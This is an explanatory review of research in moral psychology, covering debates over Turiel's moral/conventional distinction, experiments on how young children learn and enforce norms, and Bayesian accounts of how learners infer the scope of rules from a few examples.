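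Nichols had not asked whether Bill's behaviour affected anyone else. When Royzman, Leeman and Baron repeated the experiment with that question, 71 per cent said it negatively affected the other guests, and these people were more likely to say the hosts could not make it all right. The researchers also suspected that judging Bill had influenced people's answers to the disgust questionnaire, so they gave it two weeks beforehand. People's ratings of harm then predicted whether they thought the act would be wrong without a rule against it or in another country, but their sensitivity to disgust no longer did.

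This seriously weakens Nichols's explanation but gives only limited support to Turiel's view. "Negatively affected" is much weaker than "harmed". A teacher distracted by pyjamas in class is also negatively affected, and if that counts as harm, almost any breach of convention is harmful.

### When an authority permits harm

All these studies looked for harmless acts that people treat as moral violations. Kelly, Stich and their colleagues instead looked for harmful acts whose wrongness people treat as depending on authority or on time and place. They thought that earlier researchers had missed such cases by asking only about the sort of harm children do to one another. Even a study of imprisoned psychopathic murderers had used schoolyard examples.

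*Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* reports an online survey of 1,635 adults. Each read one short story, said whether the act in it was OK, and answered again after the researchers changed a detail. In six of the nine sets of stories, the detail was whether an authority had forbidden the act. The table shows the percentage who said the act was OK.

| Act | Not forbidden | Forbidden |
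|---|---|---|
| Abusing trainee commandos in mock interrogations | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| Spanking a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing a prisoner | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

The gaps are large, but some participants may have objected mainly to disobedience rather than harm. A sergeant who abuses trainees after the Pentagon has banned it, for example, both hurts people and disobeys orders. The first column is therefore more informative, because it covers the cases where nobody had forbidden the act. Most people still condemned the act in four of the six sets, as Turiel would predict, but in the other two most did not. The details of the stories also matter. The spanked pupil, for example, has been hitting other children, so the teacher's act is provoked.

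Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza ran a similar study in 2009 and asked people to explain their answers. Machery (2012), in *Delineating the Moral Domain*, reports that the figures were much the same. About half accepted harm to soldiers in training if it was authorised, and around 15 to 20 per cent accepted some instances of whipping or torture. But they often explained that the victim had consented or that the harm was useful, so Sousa and his colleagues concluded that they were not treating the rule against harm as a convention.

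Machery answers that people will nearly always find some useful purpose for a harm they accept, so a defender of Turiel's theory who allows this excuse can explain away any result. On that theory, torture should be wrong whether or not it is useful. Machery is right about usefulness, but consent is different, because a commando who agrees to rough training has given up a claim against being harmed that a prisoner still has. A theory about rights should treat the two cases differently.

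*Folk Moral Objectivism* supports the narrower claim that people treat unjust harm, rather than all harm, as wrong regardless of local opinion. In its experiments, people judged harmful acts to be objectively and universally wrong much more often when they saw the acts as unjust. This would explain why people make exceptions for consenting trainees. However, researchers would have to measure injustice separately from wrongness, because the claim becomes almost trivial if "unjust" just means "wrong, all things considered".

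### Long ago and far away

Kelly and colleagues also varied time and place. Many participants thought a ship's officer could whip a drunken sailor three hundred years ago but not in 2004. For slavery, 11 per cent said it was OK in ancient Greece and Rome and 7 per cent said it was OK in the American South. The researchers call this result "dramatic" too, although about nine in ten participants rejected slavery in both cases. The story about the officer is also ambiguous, because someone who says his behaviour was OK might mean that whipping was right in his day, or only that he could hardly have known better.

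Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, put such questions to 237 adults, most of them in small communities with little connection to modern cities. The participants were Tsimane' and Shuar people in South America, Fijian islanders, Karo Batak farmers in Indonesia, Sursurunga gardeners in Melanesia, Ukrainian villagers and urban Californians. They heard seven stories about serious wrongs, including theft, wife-beating, false testimony and rape, and rated each act on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". They then rated it again supposing that an important local person had said it was not bad, that it had happened long ago, and that it had happened in a distant society.

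In all seven societies, people judged the acts less harshly when the acts had happened long ago or far away. An authority's approval had the same effect in four societies and tended weakly in that direction in the other three. Fessler and his co-authors had predicted this on evolutionary grounds. Condemning a thief in one's own village may deter others and improve one's reputation, but condemning one in another country brings few such benefits. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* later found the same tendency in Seoul and Los Angeles, at roughly similar levels.

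Piazza and Sousa objected that most participants had not changed their ratings, and that only a minority had switched from calling an act wrong to calling it acceptable. Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016) replied in *Moral parochialism misunderstood* that those who did change mostly became more lenient. When an authority approved of the act, they outnumbered those who became harsher by more than four to one, averaged across the societies. The ratio was over nine to one when the act was set in the distant past and over eleven to one when it was set in a distant place. When the researchers reduced the scale to "bad" and "not bad", the effect remained in six of the seven societies.

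The ratios are less impressive than they look. Anyone who began at "extremely bad" could move only towards leniency. The researchers also asked about authority first, then time, then place, and the ratios rise in the same order, so some people may have softened because they were asked repeatedly. The two-category result is harder to dismiss, because it counts only people who stopped calling the act bad. But most participants still called it bad, and Turiel's test is whether an act would still be wrong, not whether it would be equally wrong. The majority therefore agreed with him, in societies very unlike the ones he had studied.

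### Is there a moral domain to find?

These disputes rest on a deeper one about what makes a judgment moral. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1950s. Some said that moral rules must apply universally, others that they must override all other rules, and others that people must enforce them by reproach or guilt, but no proposal won general acceptance. Stich complains that Turiel adopted a few of these disputed features without showing that they belong to moral judgments. If Stich is right, nobody has shown that a four-year-old who says hitting would be wrong even without a rule against it is making a moral judgment.

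One defence of the distinction treats "moral judgment" as a *natural kind*, like gold. People recognised gold long before they knew what it was. Scientists then found the properties that typical samples share and used them to rule out fool's gold. Psychologists could similarly start with clear cases such as hitting. If they found that people's answers about whether an authority could permit the act regularly go together with their answers about whether it would be wrong elsewhere, they could use that pattern to classify doubtful cases. A few exceptions would not matter, as long as the answers usually occurred together for some underlying reason.

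The philosopher Victor Kumar accepts this defence but drops harm from the cluster, so stories about flags and dogs no longer count against it. His four features are that a moral wrong is serious, general, independent of authority, and objective, meaning that if two people disagree about it, at least one must be mistaken. Stich replies that seriousness does not belong on the list, because people in one of Turiel's studies thought it worse for a boy to wear a dress to school than to steal an eraser. Also, no study had measured all four features in the same people, which is necessary to support a claim about a cluster. *Folk Moral Objectivism* partly fills this gap, since its participants often judged unjust harm to be both objectively and universally wrong.

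If moral norms are a real kind, they should also differ from other norms in ways beyond people's answers to the questions that define them. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair reported that ten imprisoned psychopaths, unlike ten other prisoners, did not distinguish moral from conventional offences, as if they lacked a specific ability. But when Aharoni and colleagues tested 109 offenders in 2012, psychopathy scores did not predict performance. Lisciandra and colleagues did find a difference among Dutch participants, who judged various acts in private and later in front of people whom the researchers had told what to say. The participants gave way to the group less often about moral wrongs, such as rape, than about other wrongs, such as failing to return a favour. But rape is also far more serious, which might be enough to explain the difference.

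Machery and Stich take seriously the idea that the moral domain is a local invention. Machery notes that every known language has words for "ought", "good" and "bad", but some have no word for "moral". Stich cites a study in which American Mormons, Muslims, Hindus, Jews and secular people sorted a long list of judgments into moral and other kinds, and the groups' answers differed strikingly. He asks why philosophers should care about one group's concept of morality more than another's if the concepts differ. He suspects that what English speakers call moral judgments are several kinds of judgment. If so, there may be no answer to whether rules about clothing are "really" moral, a question on which Haidt and Turiel disagree.

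This evidence is mostly about the word "moral". Turiel's researchers never asked children whether anything was "morally" wrong, and a community could lack the word and still think that a chief can change the rules about dress but can't make it right to beat a child. To show that the distinction itself exists only in some cultures, researchers would have to find people who don't separate rules that authorities can change from rules that they can't. Nisan's villagers and the Hindus of Bhubaneswar come closest, but even they may make the same distinction and just sort some rules differently.

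Kelly and Stich prefer a theory on which people have an innate system for learning whatever norms their community enforces, and this system doesn't divide norms into moral and conventional ones. People can learn separately, for each rule, whom it binds and how bad it is to break it. The theory easily accommodates the findings about Hindu widows, flags and whipped sailors, but it would accommodate almost any other findings too. It also does not by itself explain why the rule against hitting has such similar features in Korea, Nigeria and California.

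### Which of Turiel's results are robust

Two criticisms apply even to the modest claim. Fitton and Dowker reported in 2002 that children stopped distinguishing moral from conventional offences when they considered the two equally serious. This was a single conference paper, but few of the standard comparisons rule out the possibility that children may be responding to seriousness, since the moral offence, such as hitting, is usually worse than the conventional one, such as chewing gum. Theriault and Young (2018) add that the original experiments support conclusions only about the particular acts they tested.

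The result for those familiar acts is still robust. Children in many countries, and adults too, treat unprovoked harm as worse than a breach of classroom rules and less likely to become acceptable if an authority permits it. Fitton and Dowker's finding concerns only why they do so. The link between harm and the moral pattern also extends to serious adult wrongs, provided that it covers only harm people see as unjust and that an act can count as "still wrong" even when people judge it less wrong. The converse, that people treat harmless acts as conventional, fails too often to be a general rule. Researchers should therefore ask separately about harm, authority and other places, since a person's answer to one question does not reliably predict the answers to the others.

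## How children under five pick up, enforce and internalise norms

Children have to learn what the rules are before they can sort them into kinds. Much of this learning happens before they are old enough to be interviewed, so researchers have inferred it from what infants reach for and what toddlers object to.

### Infants who reach for the helper

Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007), in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, showed infants a puppet play in which a wooden shape with eyes repeatedly failed to climb a hill. Sometimes one character pushed it up from below, and sometimes another pushed it down from above. Once an infant lost interest, an experimenter held out both characters. Fourteen of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Infants also preferred a helper to a neutral character, and a neutral character to a hinderer, so they seemed to like helping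 and dislike hindering. The researchers suggested that this capacity to evaluate others might be the foundation of moral thought and that it was a biological adaptation.

That is a large conclusion to draw from so few infants. Critics also argued that the infants might simply have liked watching the climber bounce at the top of the hill. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2025) reported a replication by 37 laboratories on five continents. The laboratories tested 1,018 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months and included 567 in the analysis. About 49 per cent of those who saw the climber chose the helper. When the characters pushed a lifeless object instead, about 56 per cent chose the character that had pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from the 50 per cent expected by chance.

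In the original study, 26 of 28 infants (93 per cent) chose the helper. If the true figure were close to that, a replication of this size would have found a clear preference. The published *Correction to "Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers"* (2025) reports no main effect of whether infants had watched the play until their interest fell, which counts against the explanation that some had not watched for long enough. Lucca and colleagues conclude that the preference is weaker than the original study suggested, develops later, or does not exist. Their result applies only to the hill play, and experiments with other puppet plays may replicate better.

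Even an infant who reliably preferred the helper might just like it or expect it to be nice to her. To conclude that she held a norm, researchers would need some sign that she thought the hinderer had violated a standard that applied to everyone.

Around their first birthday, infants expect different people to use the same word for an object and to use a tool in the same way, but they do not expect people to share tastes. Schmidt and Rakoczy point out that infants may only be predicting what people will do. In the second year, some toddlers show concern when a tool does not work properly, and call it "broken". In 1982, Pea found that two- and three-year-olds corrected adults who said something plainly false, such as that the dog was on the mat when it wasn't. A correction is better evidence that a child understands a norm than a reach or a look, because the child is treating what the person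 said as an error.

### The daxing experiment

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) used children's corrections as a measure. They tested 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds from German-speaking day-care centres. A hand puppet called Max first made some practical mistakes, such as forgetting something he needed for a task, so that the children got used to correcting him.

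While Max was away, an adult brought out a board with a gutter at one end, a block and a wooden bat. She used the bat to push the block along the board into the gutter, and called this "daxing". She also tipped the board so that the block slid into the gutter, but treated this as a mistake. The child then had a turn. Max came back, announced that he was going to dax, and tipped the board.

In the control condition, the adult presented pushing and tipping as equally good options and gave neither a name. Max said only that he was going to show the child something, then tipped the board as before. Each child did two tasks in each condition, with different objects. A child who disliked tipping, or who enjoyed telling puppets what to do, should have objected equally in both conditions. So only the extra protests in the daxing condition are evidence that children saw a mistake.

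The researchers counted a protest as normative if it referred to a standard, as in "It does not go like this!" They counted "Take the stick!" as imperative, since a child might say it only because she wanted Max to use the stick. Three-year-olds made more normative protests when Max claimed to be daxing than in the control condition. Two-year-olds did not, but when the researchers counted imperative protests too, both age groups protested more in the daxing condition.

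This result is weaker than it looks, because the adult had already shown the children that tipping was a mistake and they might just have copied her reaction. Rakoczy and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment with 24 three-year-olds. The children first used blocks for building. Then they learned a game in which a two-coloured block served as a die, and a player could put another block through a hole in a wall only if the die showed blue. Nobody treated building as wrong. Max then said either that he would play the game too or that he would rather build, and in both cases he built. Children protested much more when he had said he would play. His announcement accounted for about half of the variation in normative protests, excluding differences in how much each child protested overall.

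The children may also have objected because Max had said he would do one thing and then did another. Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues (2009) made this explanation less likely in *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games* by using location to mark the game. Familiar objects had their ordinary use in one location and a special use in the other, where people played. Three-year-olds protested against the ordinary use only in the game location, where it was a mistake. With simpler games, two-year-olds also distinguished a puppet who was playing from one who had opted out, though less explicitly.

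Children who had corrected Max's practical blunders also tended to protest more in the 2008 games. The correlation was 0.46, or 0.32 after controlling for age. Some of the silent children may therefore have noticed his mistakes but been reluctant to interfere, so the experiments probably understate how many children understood the rule.

*Developing an understanding of social norms and games* objects that the rules defining a game are not social norms. A player who moves a pawn backwards, an example from *Young children enforce social norms* (2012), is no longer playing chess properly but has not necessarily wronged anyone. A child who corrects Max might just be telling him what daxing is, as she might tell him that a cow is not a horse. The paper also argues that in ordinary play children negotiate norms as they go along instead of applying a fixed code.

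This is a good reason not to base a theory of norms entirely on made-up games. But three-year-olds also protest when someone destroys or steals another person's property, and they defend an owner's right to use her things. Property norms do not define a game, so not all of children's protests can be explanations of how to play one.

### How little evidence children need

In the daxing experiments, an adult taught the child the game. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) left out the teaching. An adult performed a new action in front of three-year-olds without saying that this was how people did it. The children still treated the action as having a right and a wrong way if the adult seemed to know it well already, but not if she seemed to be inventing it on the spot. It made no difference whether she behaved like a teacher.

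In a 2016 study by Schmidt and colleagues, three-year-olds happened to see a stranger take junk out of a rubbish bag and do something with no clear purpose, such as pushing a damaged snail shell forward with a piece of wood. The children copied the action and protested when somebody else used the junk differently. They did not protest if the stranger had made the action look accidental. Schmidt and Rakoczy call this tendency *promiscuous normativity*, and suggest that children may assume a social action follows a norm unless they see a sign that it doesn't.

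The 2011 result makes this suggestion look too strong. Children in that study did not infer a rule when an adult seemed to be improvising, even though she acted on purpose. Perhaps the stranger with the snail shell looked as if he knew what he was doing. Children can infer a norm from a single action, but the action has to look deliberate and perhaps familiar to the person doing it.

A similar assumption may explain why children copy useless steps, such as tapping a box before opening it. They appear to think custom requires these steps, rather than that the steps help. They tend to leave them out when the aim is to get a result efficiently, and they protest when other people leave them out of a procedure that seems conventional. Thinking so is reasonable for someone who does not yet know why people shake hands or blow out candles.

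Children are stricter about what counts as a rule when they help to make it. In another experiment, three-year-olds and several puppets discussed how to play a new game. The children enforced a rule if everyone agreed on it, but not if anyone dissented, even when 90 per cent of the players agreed. Children accepted a single stranger's rule when nobody disagreed, but here the dissenting player gave them a reason to think that the question was still open.

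This result is hard to reconcile with Piaget's view that children come to see game rules as agreements only at about ten. A study of five-year-olds fits his view better. In *Young children's creation and transmission of social norms* (Göckeritz and colleagues, 2014), children had to operate an apparatus together to get rewards, and they invented rules about who should do what. They later taught these rules to children who did not know the apparatus, presenting them as general facts ("One should do it this way!") and not renegotiating them.

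Schmidt and Rakoczy conclude that the children treated their own inventions as if they had discovered them. But adults also teach rules this way, even when they know that people invented them. Someone who explains that bishops move diagonally knows that people could have invented a different game, but saying so would only confuse a beginner. To find out whether the five-year-olds had forgotten where their rules came from, the researchers would have had to ask them whether the group could change the rules.

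### Whom children correct, and for what

Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) describe children's understanding of norms as "agent-neutral", meaning that a child applies a rule to anyone who is playing, not just to herself. But children criticise members of their own group more than outsiders for breaking arbitrary game rules, though they criticise both equally for breaking moral norms.

This supports Turiel's distinction without requiring children to imagine a school with different rules, which some of them seem to find difficult. A rule about daxing may hold only for people who share the custom, while a rule against destroying someone's picture applies to visitors too. Children also correct insiders and outsiders equally for using an ineffective tool, such as trying to draw with something that will not draw. Since this is a minor fault, the results can't be explained entirely by children overlooking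 outsiders' minor faults and objecting to serious ones. A better explanation is that whether a tool works does not depend on the user's group.

Intentions also matter more for some norms than for others. Children did not protest when a puppet caused harm because an external constraint left it no choice, but they still often protested when a constrained puppet sorted objects wrongly. This makes sense if protests about harm partly express blame, while protests about sorting mainly point out a mistake.

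Three-year-olds can tell which of two people has made a mistake. Rakoczy and Tomasello had one person speak and another act. When the speaker described the other person's action incorrectly, the children corrected the speaker. When the speaker gave an instruction and the other person did something else, the children corrected the person acting. The words and the action didn't match in either case, so the children could not have been reacting to the mismatch alone.

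### From "is" to "ought"

A child who sees a whole group behave the same way has more reason to suspect a rule than one who sees a single stranger do so. To study this inference, Steven Roberts, Susan Gelman and Arnold Ho told children aged four to thirteen about two imaginary groups, Hibbles and Glerks, who had different harmless habits, such as eating different kinds of berries. The children then judged a Hibble who ate berries that Glerks usually ate. They tended to disapprove, especially the younger ones, even though nobody had told them that Hibbles had to eat particular berries.

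The children had learned only how common a behaviour was, but they inferred that people should behave that way. This may be a sensible way to learn, because adults rarely list the rules a child will need. Following a habit as if it were a rule usually does her little harm, whereas people will scold her if she breaks a rule she took for a habit. She also has to judge how widely a rule applies, which Bayesian models treat as a choice between broader and narrower hypotheses.

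When a child mistakes a habit for a rule, much of the harm falls on other people. A girl who has met only female nurses may decide that boys ought not to become nurses, and tell her brother so. Roberts and his colleagues connected their findings with stereotyping for this reason. The inference also makes existing customs, including unfair ones, seem justified just because they exist. Children disapprove less as they get older, which suggests that they partly overcome the tendency, but it is unclear whether they learn to separate habits from rules or just become more tolerant.

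Children cannot rely on frequency alone, however. Toddlers often see hitting and grabbing, but they do not conclude that people ought to do either, since the victim's reaction and adults' disapproval are evidence against it. An experiment about Hibbles eating berries gives children no such evidence, so it may make them look more dependent on frequency than they are in ordinary life.

Schmidt and Rakoczy discuss Cecilia Heyes's theory that young children first learn norms with the same general abilities they use to learn other statistical patterns. In her view, real normative thought comes considerably later and depends on language, cultural learning and a complex understanding of other minds. Kelly and Stich instead prefer the theory that people have an innate system for learning norms.

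The protests of three-year-olds are hard for Heyes to explain, because the children seem to be saying that what Max did was wrong, not just unusual. She could reply that they had learned what people usually do after saying "I'm going to dax", and were pointing out that Max had done something else. But people do not normally tell others off for being unusual, so she would still have to explain why the children try to correct him. The experiments do not show that the motive to correct others requires a special mechanism, since children might learn it from being corrected themselves.

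### Enforcement in other societies

Much of this evidence comes from children in Western cities, who may get more practice than others in giving their opinions to unfamiliar adults. In 2022, Patricia Kanngiesser and colleagues reported a study of 376 children aged five to eight in eight societies. Each child learned a rule for sorting objects and then watched another child sort them. Sometimes the other child had learned a different rule and so seemed to be breaking the first child's rule. Children in all eight societies intervened when this happened, but how often and how they did so varied. Rural children corrected others more often than urban children did.

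This study also shows that children enforce rules on real children, not only on puppets. Because children intervene in different ways, a researcher who counted only spoken protests might wrongly conclude that those who intervene in other ways do not understand the norm.

Punishment seems to develop later than protest. In a 2020 study, Bailey House and colleagues tested 603 children aged four to fourteen in six societies. Children began to punish selfishness towards third parties only in middle childhood, in a similar pattern across the societies. In some societies, information about what was right began to affect children's punishment at about the same age. This later start does not contradict the findings about three-year-olds, because taking something away from a selfish person is more drastic than telling a puppet that it has made a mistake. But neither study tested children that young,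 so together they are better evidence that enforcement is widespread among schoolchildren than that it appears everywhere at three.

### From obeying to internalising

A child who corrects a puppet may still break the same rule when nobody is watching. She has internalised the rule when she follows it without supervision and for its own sake. The psychologist Grazyna Kochanska looked for early signs of internalisation in how toddlers obey. In her studies, a mother asked her child to tidy up toys, or told the child not to touch attractive toys on a shelf. A child showed *committed compliance* if she adopted her mother's aim, for instance by tidying eagerly without reminders. She showed *situational compliance* if she cooperated only while her mother kept prompting her.

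In a 2001 study, Kochanska, Coy and Murray followed 108 children from 14 to 45 months of age. At every age, the children found it easier to leave attractive toys alone than to keep tidying. Committed compliance was related to how well they kept their mother's rules when alone, but situational compliance was not. Simpler measures, such as Dahl's record of how often toddlers complied at once, do not separate children who had accepted the rule from those who had only given way.

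However, the explanation could be the child's self-control. A child who can easily concentrate on a dull task will tidy without reminders and continue when her mother leaves the room, even if she cares no more about the rule than other children do.

Martin Hoffman thought internalisation depended on how parents discipline their children. He distinguished between *power assertion*, such as threats and smacking, *love withdrawal*, such as ignoring the child, and *induction*, in which the parent explains how the child's behaviour affects someone else. A father who says "You knocked down his tower, and now he's crying" is using induction. The explanation directs the child's attention to the victim, so that she feels sympathy, and shows her that she caused the distress, which turns sympathy into guilt. Hoffman thought some pressure was necessary to make a child listen, but too much would make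 her worry about herself. If the discipline works, she later remembers the idea about harm but forgets who gave it to her, so it seems to be her own.

This theory would combine Turiel's explanation with that of the social-learning theorists. Children would learn from the victim's tears, but adults would help them notice the tears and connect them to what they had done.

Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein reported evidence for it in 1967. Among middle-class seventh-graders, those whose mothers often used induction tended to show more advanced moral development, and those whose mothers often used power assertion tended to show less. The pattern was much weaker among working-class children. The seventh-graders were about twelve, but Zahn-Waxler, Radke-Yarrow and King found something similar in a small group of toddlers in 1979. Toddlers were more likely to try to make up for harm they had done if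 their mothers explained, with strong feeling, the consequences for the victim.

Such correlations do not show that explanations cause internalisation. The child's behaviour may cause the discipline, since a mother can reason calmly with a child who listens but may end up shouting at a defiant one. A sympathetic mother may also have a sympathetic child because they share genes. Measuring discipline and internalisation at several ages helps to establish which came first, but it does not remove the influence of temperament present from the start. Kochanska's work suggests that temperament also changes the effect of discipline. Gentle discipline predicted later conscience in fearful toddlers, but in fearless ones a close and cooperative relationship with the mother was the better predictor.

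Experiments can separate cause from effect, though only on a small scale. In 1963, Elliot Aronson and Merrill Carlsmith forbade 22 preschool children to play with a toy they liked and left them alone with it. Each child took part twice, once after a mild threat and once after a severe one. None of the children played with the toy. Eight of them liked it less than before after the mild threat, but none did after the severe one. Aronson and Carlsmith reasoned that a severe threat gives a child enough reason to stay away, while a child who gets a mild one has to find her own reason. This agrees with Hoffman's view that heavy pressure works against internalisation. But the children only had to leave a toy alone for a few minutes, and nobody told them that touching it would hurt anyone.

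## How a learner infers the scope of a rule from a few examples

A father tells his daughter not to leave toys on the stairs. She could think the rule only forbids her from leaving toys there herself, or that it also requires her to pick up the truck her brother left. The first reading is *act-based*, because the rule forbids only bringing about an outcome. The second is *outcome-based*, because the rule also forbids letting the outcome happen or continue. People understand many rules as act-based. For example, someone who keeps her own promises has followed the rule about promises, even if she does nothing to stop her neighbours from breaking theirs.

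Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, point out that outside the law people rarely state the full scope of a rule. They cite research on family conversations in which parents gave young children little explicit moral instruction, most of it "no!" or "don't!". Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argued that a learner can still work out the scope of a rule by ordinary statistical reasoning. The philosopher Shaun Nichols extended the argument to several other features of rules in *Rational rules* (2021).

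### The size principle

May's (2023) *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* explains the central idea with dice. A friend has dice with anything from six to ten sides. She picks one at random and rolls it twelve times without getting more than five. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but they would be a strange coincidence from a ten-sided die. The same twelve numbers are about 460 times as likely to come from a six-sided die.

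The two readings of the father's rule are related in a similar way, since the outcome-based rule forbids everything the act-based rule forbids and more besides. Suppose that a rule covers a certain number of equally likely kinds of violation, its *size*, and that a learner sees *n* examples that all fit it. The size principle then gives the probability of the examples:

P(examples | rule) = (1/size)^n

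Suppose the act-based rule covers 2 kinds of violation, dropping toys on the stairs and forgetting them there after a game. The outcome-based rule covers 8, including walking past a brother's truck. The girl hears three complaints, all about toys she left herself. Their probability is (1/2)³, or 1/8, under the narrow rule and (1/8)³, or 1/512, under the wide one, so the complaints favour the narrow rule by 64 to 1. Even if she began by thinking the wide rule nine times as likely, the odds are 64 to 9 for the narrow one, a probability of about 0.88. That probability would have been 0.31 after one complaint and 0.64 after two. But a single complaint about her brother's truck would eliminate the narrow rule, however many examples had supported it.

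This calculation assumes that the father's examples are a random sample of all the ways to break his rule. If he instead comments only on toys his daughter has left, whichever rule he has in mind, the three complaints are equally likely under both rules. The ratio is then 1 to 1, and the probability of the narrow rule stays at 0.10. So the same evidence can leave her nearly convinced of the narrow rule or still doubtful of it, depending on how she thinks her father picks his examples.

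### Acts and outcomes

The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) describes how Nichols and colleagues tested the idea. People read examples in which somebody broke a rule by doing something that caused a certain outcome, and then judged new cases. They extended the rule to other actions that caused other outcomes, but not to failures to prevent an outcome.

Ayars and Nichols (2017) note in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that one example was enough for people in these experiments to infer an act-based rule. The size principle alone cannot explain this. If there are as many ways to allow an outcome as to produce it, one example only doubles the odds in favour of the act-based rule. People must already have been inclined to read rules as act-based.

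The inclination could be innate, but Ayars and Nichols suggest that people acquire it as an *overhypothesis*, a belief about what rules are generally like. Someone who has opened several bags of marbles and found each bag all one colour will expect the next bag to be all one colour too, without knowing which colour. Similarly, a person who has learned many act-based rules will expect the next rule to be act-based. After Ayars and Nichols taught people three outcome-based rules, those people were more likely to think that a new rule also forbade allowing the outcome. People who had first read about laws that punish accidents were also more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

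So a few examples can shift the inclination, but this does not show that examples created it. People might also be able to adjust an innate assumption. The overhypothesis also cannot explain how children learn their first act-based rules, because they have no earlier rules to generalise from. The account has to rely on the size principle to explain those first rules, and these experiments did not test small children.

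### Whom a rule binds

Partington and colleagues did test children, though on a different aspect of scope. They borrowed two groups of characters, the Hibbles and the Glerks, from Roberts's studies of how children turn habits into rules. About a hundred of these characters lived on an island, and roughly a third of each group wore ribbons. Participants watched a video that singled out four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, each with the words "This is against the rule." They then judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was also breaking the rule.

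The researchers varied the size of the first group. If the rule bans ribbons for everyone and Glerks are a fifth of the population, the chance that four random offenders are all Glerks is 1 in 625. If Glerks are four-fifths of the population, the chance is about 2 in 5. Four Glerk offenders are therefore strong evidence that the rule applies only to Glerks in the first case, but weak evidence in the second. The table shows how often people applied the rule to the other group, and how often a learner with no initial preference between the two rules would do so.

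| Size of the group with the four offenders | Learner with no preference | 480 adults | 120 children aged 5–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the island | under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |

Adults took account of the size of the group, as the theory predicts. But they applied the rule to everyone much more often than the model predicts, which Partington and colleagues attribute to an initial leaning towards inclusive rules. No single leaning fits the figures, though. To reach 28 per cent in the first row, a learner would have to start out thinking an inclusive rule about 240 times as likely as a narrow one. A learner with that leaning would choose the inclusive rule 99 per cent of the time in the last row, where only 48 per cent of the adults' answers were inclusive. People's initial leanings may differ enormously, but a simpler explanation is that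 many adults gave the four examples less weight than they have in the formula, for instance because they thought the video just happened to show Glerks.

Among the children, group size made no reliable difference overall, but an effect appeared when the researchers took age into account. Seven- and eight-year-olds applied the rule to everyone, including a visitor to the island, in 24 per cent of trials when the offenders came from the small group and 55 per cent when they came from the large one. For five- and six-year-olds the figures were 62 and 58 per cent. These percentages exclude the 22 per cent of trials in which a child did not apply the rule even to another member of the offenders' own group. Some children may not have followed the task in those trials.

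The younger children can probably use such statistics, despite their answers. In an earlier study by Kushnir, Xu and Wellman, three- and four-year-olds saw someone pick blue flowers out of a box that held mostly red circles, and inferred that the person liked blue flowers. Younger children may assume that tastes vary from person to person but that rules apply to everyone. When the children on the island task stated the rule in their own words, their answers showed some sensitivity to the size of the group, and this sensitivity increased with age.

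This result fits poorly with the theory that children automatically treat a group's habits as rules for that group. In Roberts's studies, younger children were the most inclined to do this, but in the island study they were the least inclined to restrict a rule to one group. The difference may be due to what the children heard, since Roberts described what each group generally does, whereas the island video labelled particular violations.

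In *Is children's norm learning rational?*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2021) also object to how researchers have measured tribal bias, which is usually by comparing children's answers with chance. If all the evidence concerns one group, even an unbiased learner should conclude that the rule probably applies only to that group, so a majority of narrow answers is not evidence of bias. This criticism is fair, but it also means that bias is harder to detect, because biased and unbiased children will often give the same answer.

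### Acts that no rule mentions

No matter how many rules a child learns, she will meet situations they don't cover. She may assume that anything not explicitly forbidden is allowed, which philosophers call the principle of natural liberty, or that anything not explicitly allowed is forbidden, which they call the principle of residual prohibition. In *Unspoken Rules* (2018), Nichols and Gaus predicted that people would choose between these principles based on the kind of rule they had heard. A helpful teacher would have no reason to list what is allowed unless she thought other things were forbidden.

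Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues repeated the test in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (2023). Adults read about a farm with four barns and only two rules for its mice. The rules either allowed the mice to visit the red and yellow barns or prohibited them from visiting either. The adults then rated how permissible it was to visit the green barn on a scale from 1 to 6. The average rating was 1.9 after the permissions and 5.7 after the prohibitions. Nichols and Gaus found that people who had learned one permission and one prohibition still tended to treat acts not covered by the rules as permitted, but less so if the act might do harm.

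Children aged four to six heard a simpler version. After two permissions, 23 of 34 said it was not okay to visit the green barn, and after two prohibitions, 25 of 35 said it was okay. But after hearing that mice *have to* visit the red and yellow barns, 23 of 33 said visiting the green one was not okay. Adults given the same duties were divided, though slightly permissive on average. *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), a later study of 120 children, found that those who had heard prohibitions remained restrictive about new acts until age five.

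The youngest children tended to extend a ban to barns that nobody had mentioned, just as five- and six-year-olds on the island extended a ban to people nobody had accused. Both groups inferred wider rules than the examples required. This isn't necessarily poor reasoning, since a four-year-old who hears that two barns are off limits may conclude that mice should keep out of barns. But the size principle favours the opposite, a narrow reading, and children make these wide inferences at the ages when they are learning many of their first rules.

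The adults also had the advantage of knowing that the rule book was complete, which children at home never know. A child who has heard two prohibitions doesn't know how many more there are, so it is sensible for her to be cautious until she does.

### Agreement as evidence that a rule is universal

Nichols thinks people learn whether a norm holds everywhere from how widely others agree with it. If nearly everyone agrees, the simplest explanation is that the claim is just true, but if opinion is divided, each side may be right by its own standard. May illustrates this with a child in Australia who learns that July is a winter month, then hears people in a film say that it is in summer. It makes more sense for her to conclude that the answer depends on where one lives than that one side is wrong.

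Earlier studies found that people are more likely to regard a moral claim as universally true if they think most others accept it. That could be because people who are sure of something assume that others agree with them. In *Rational learners and metaethics* (2020), Ayars and Nichols report experiments indicating that people also reason in the other direction, from agreement to universal truth.

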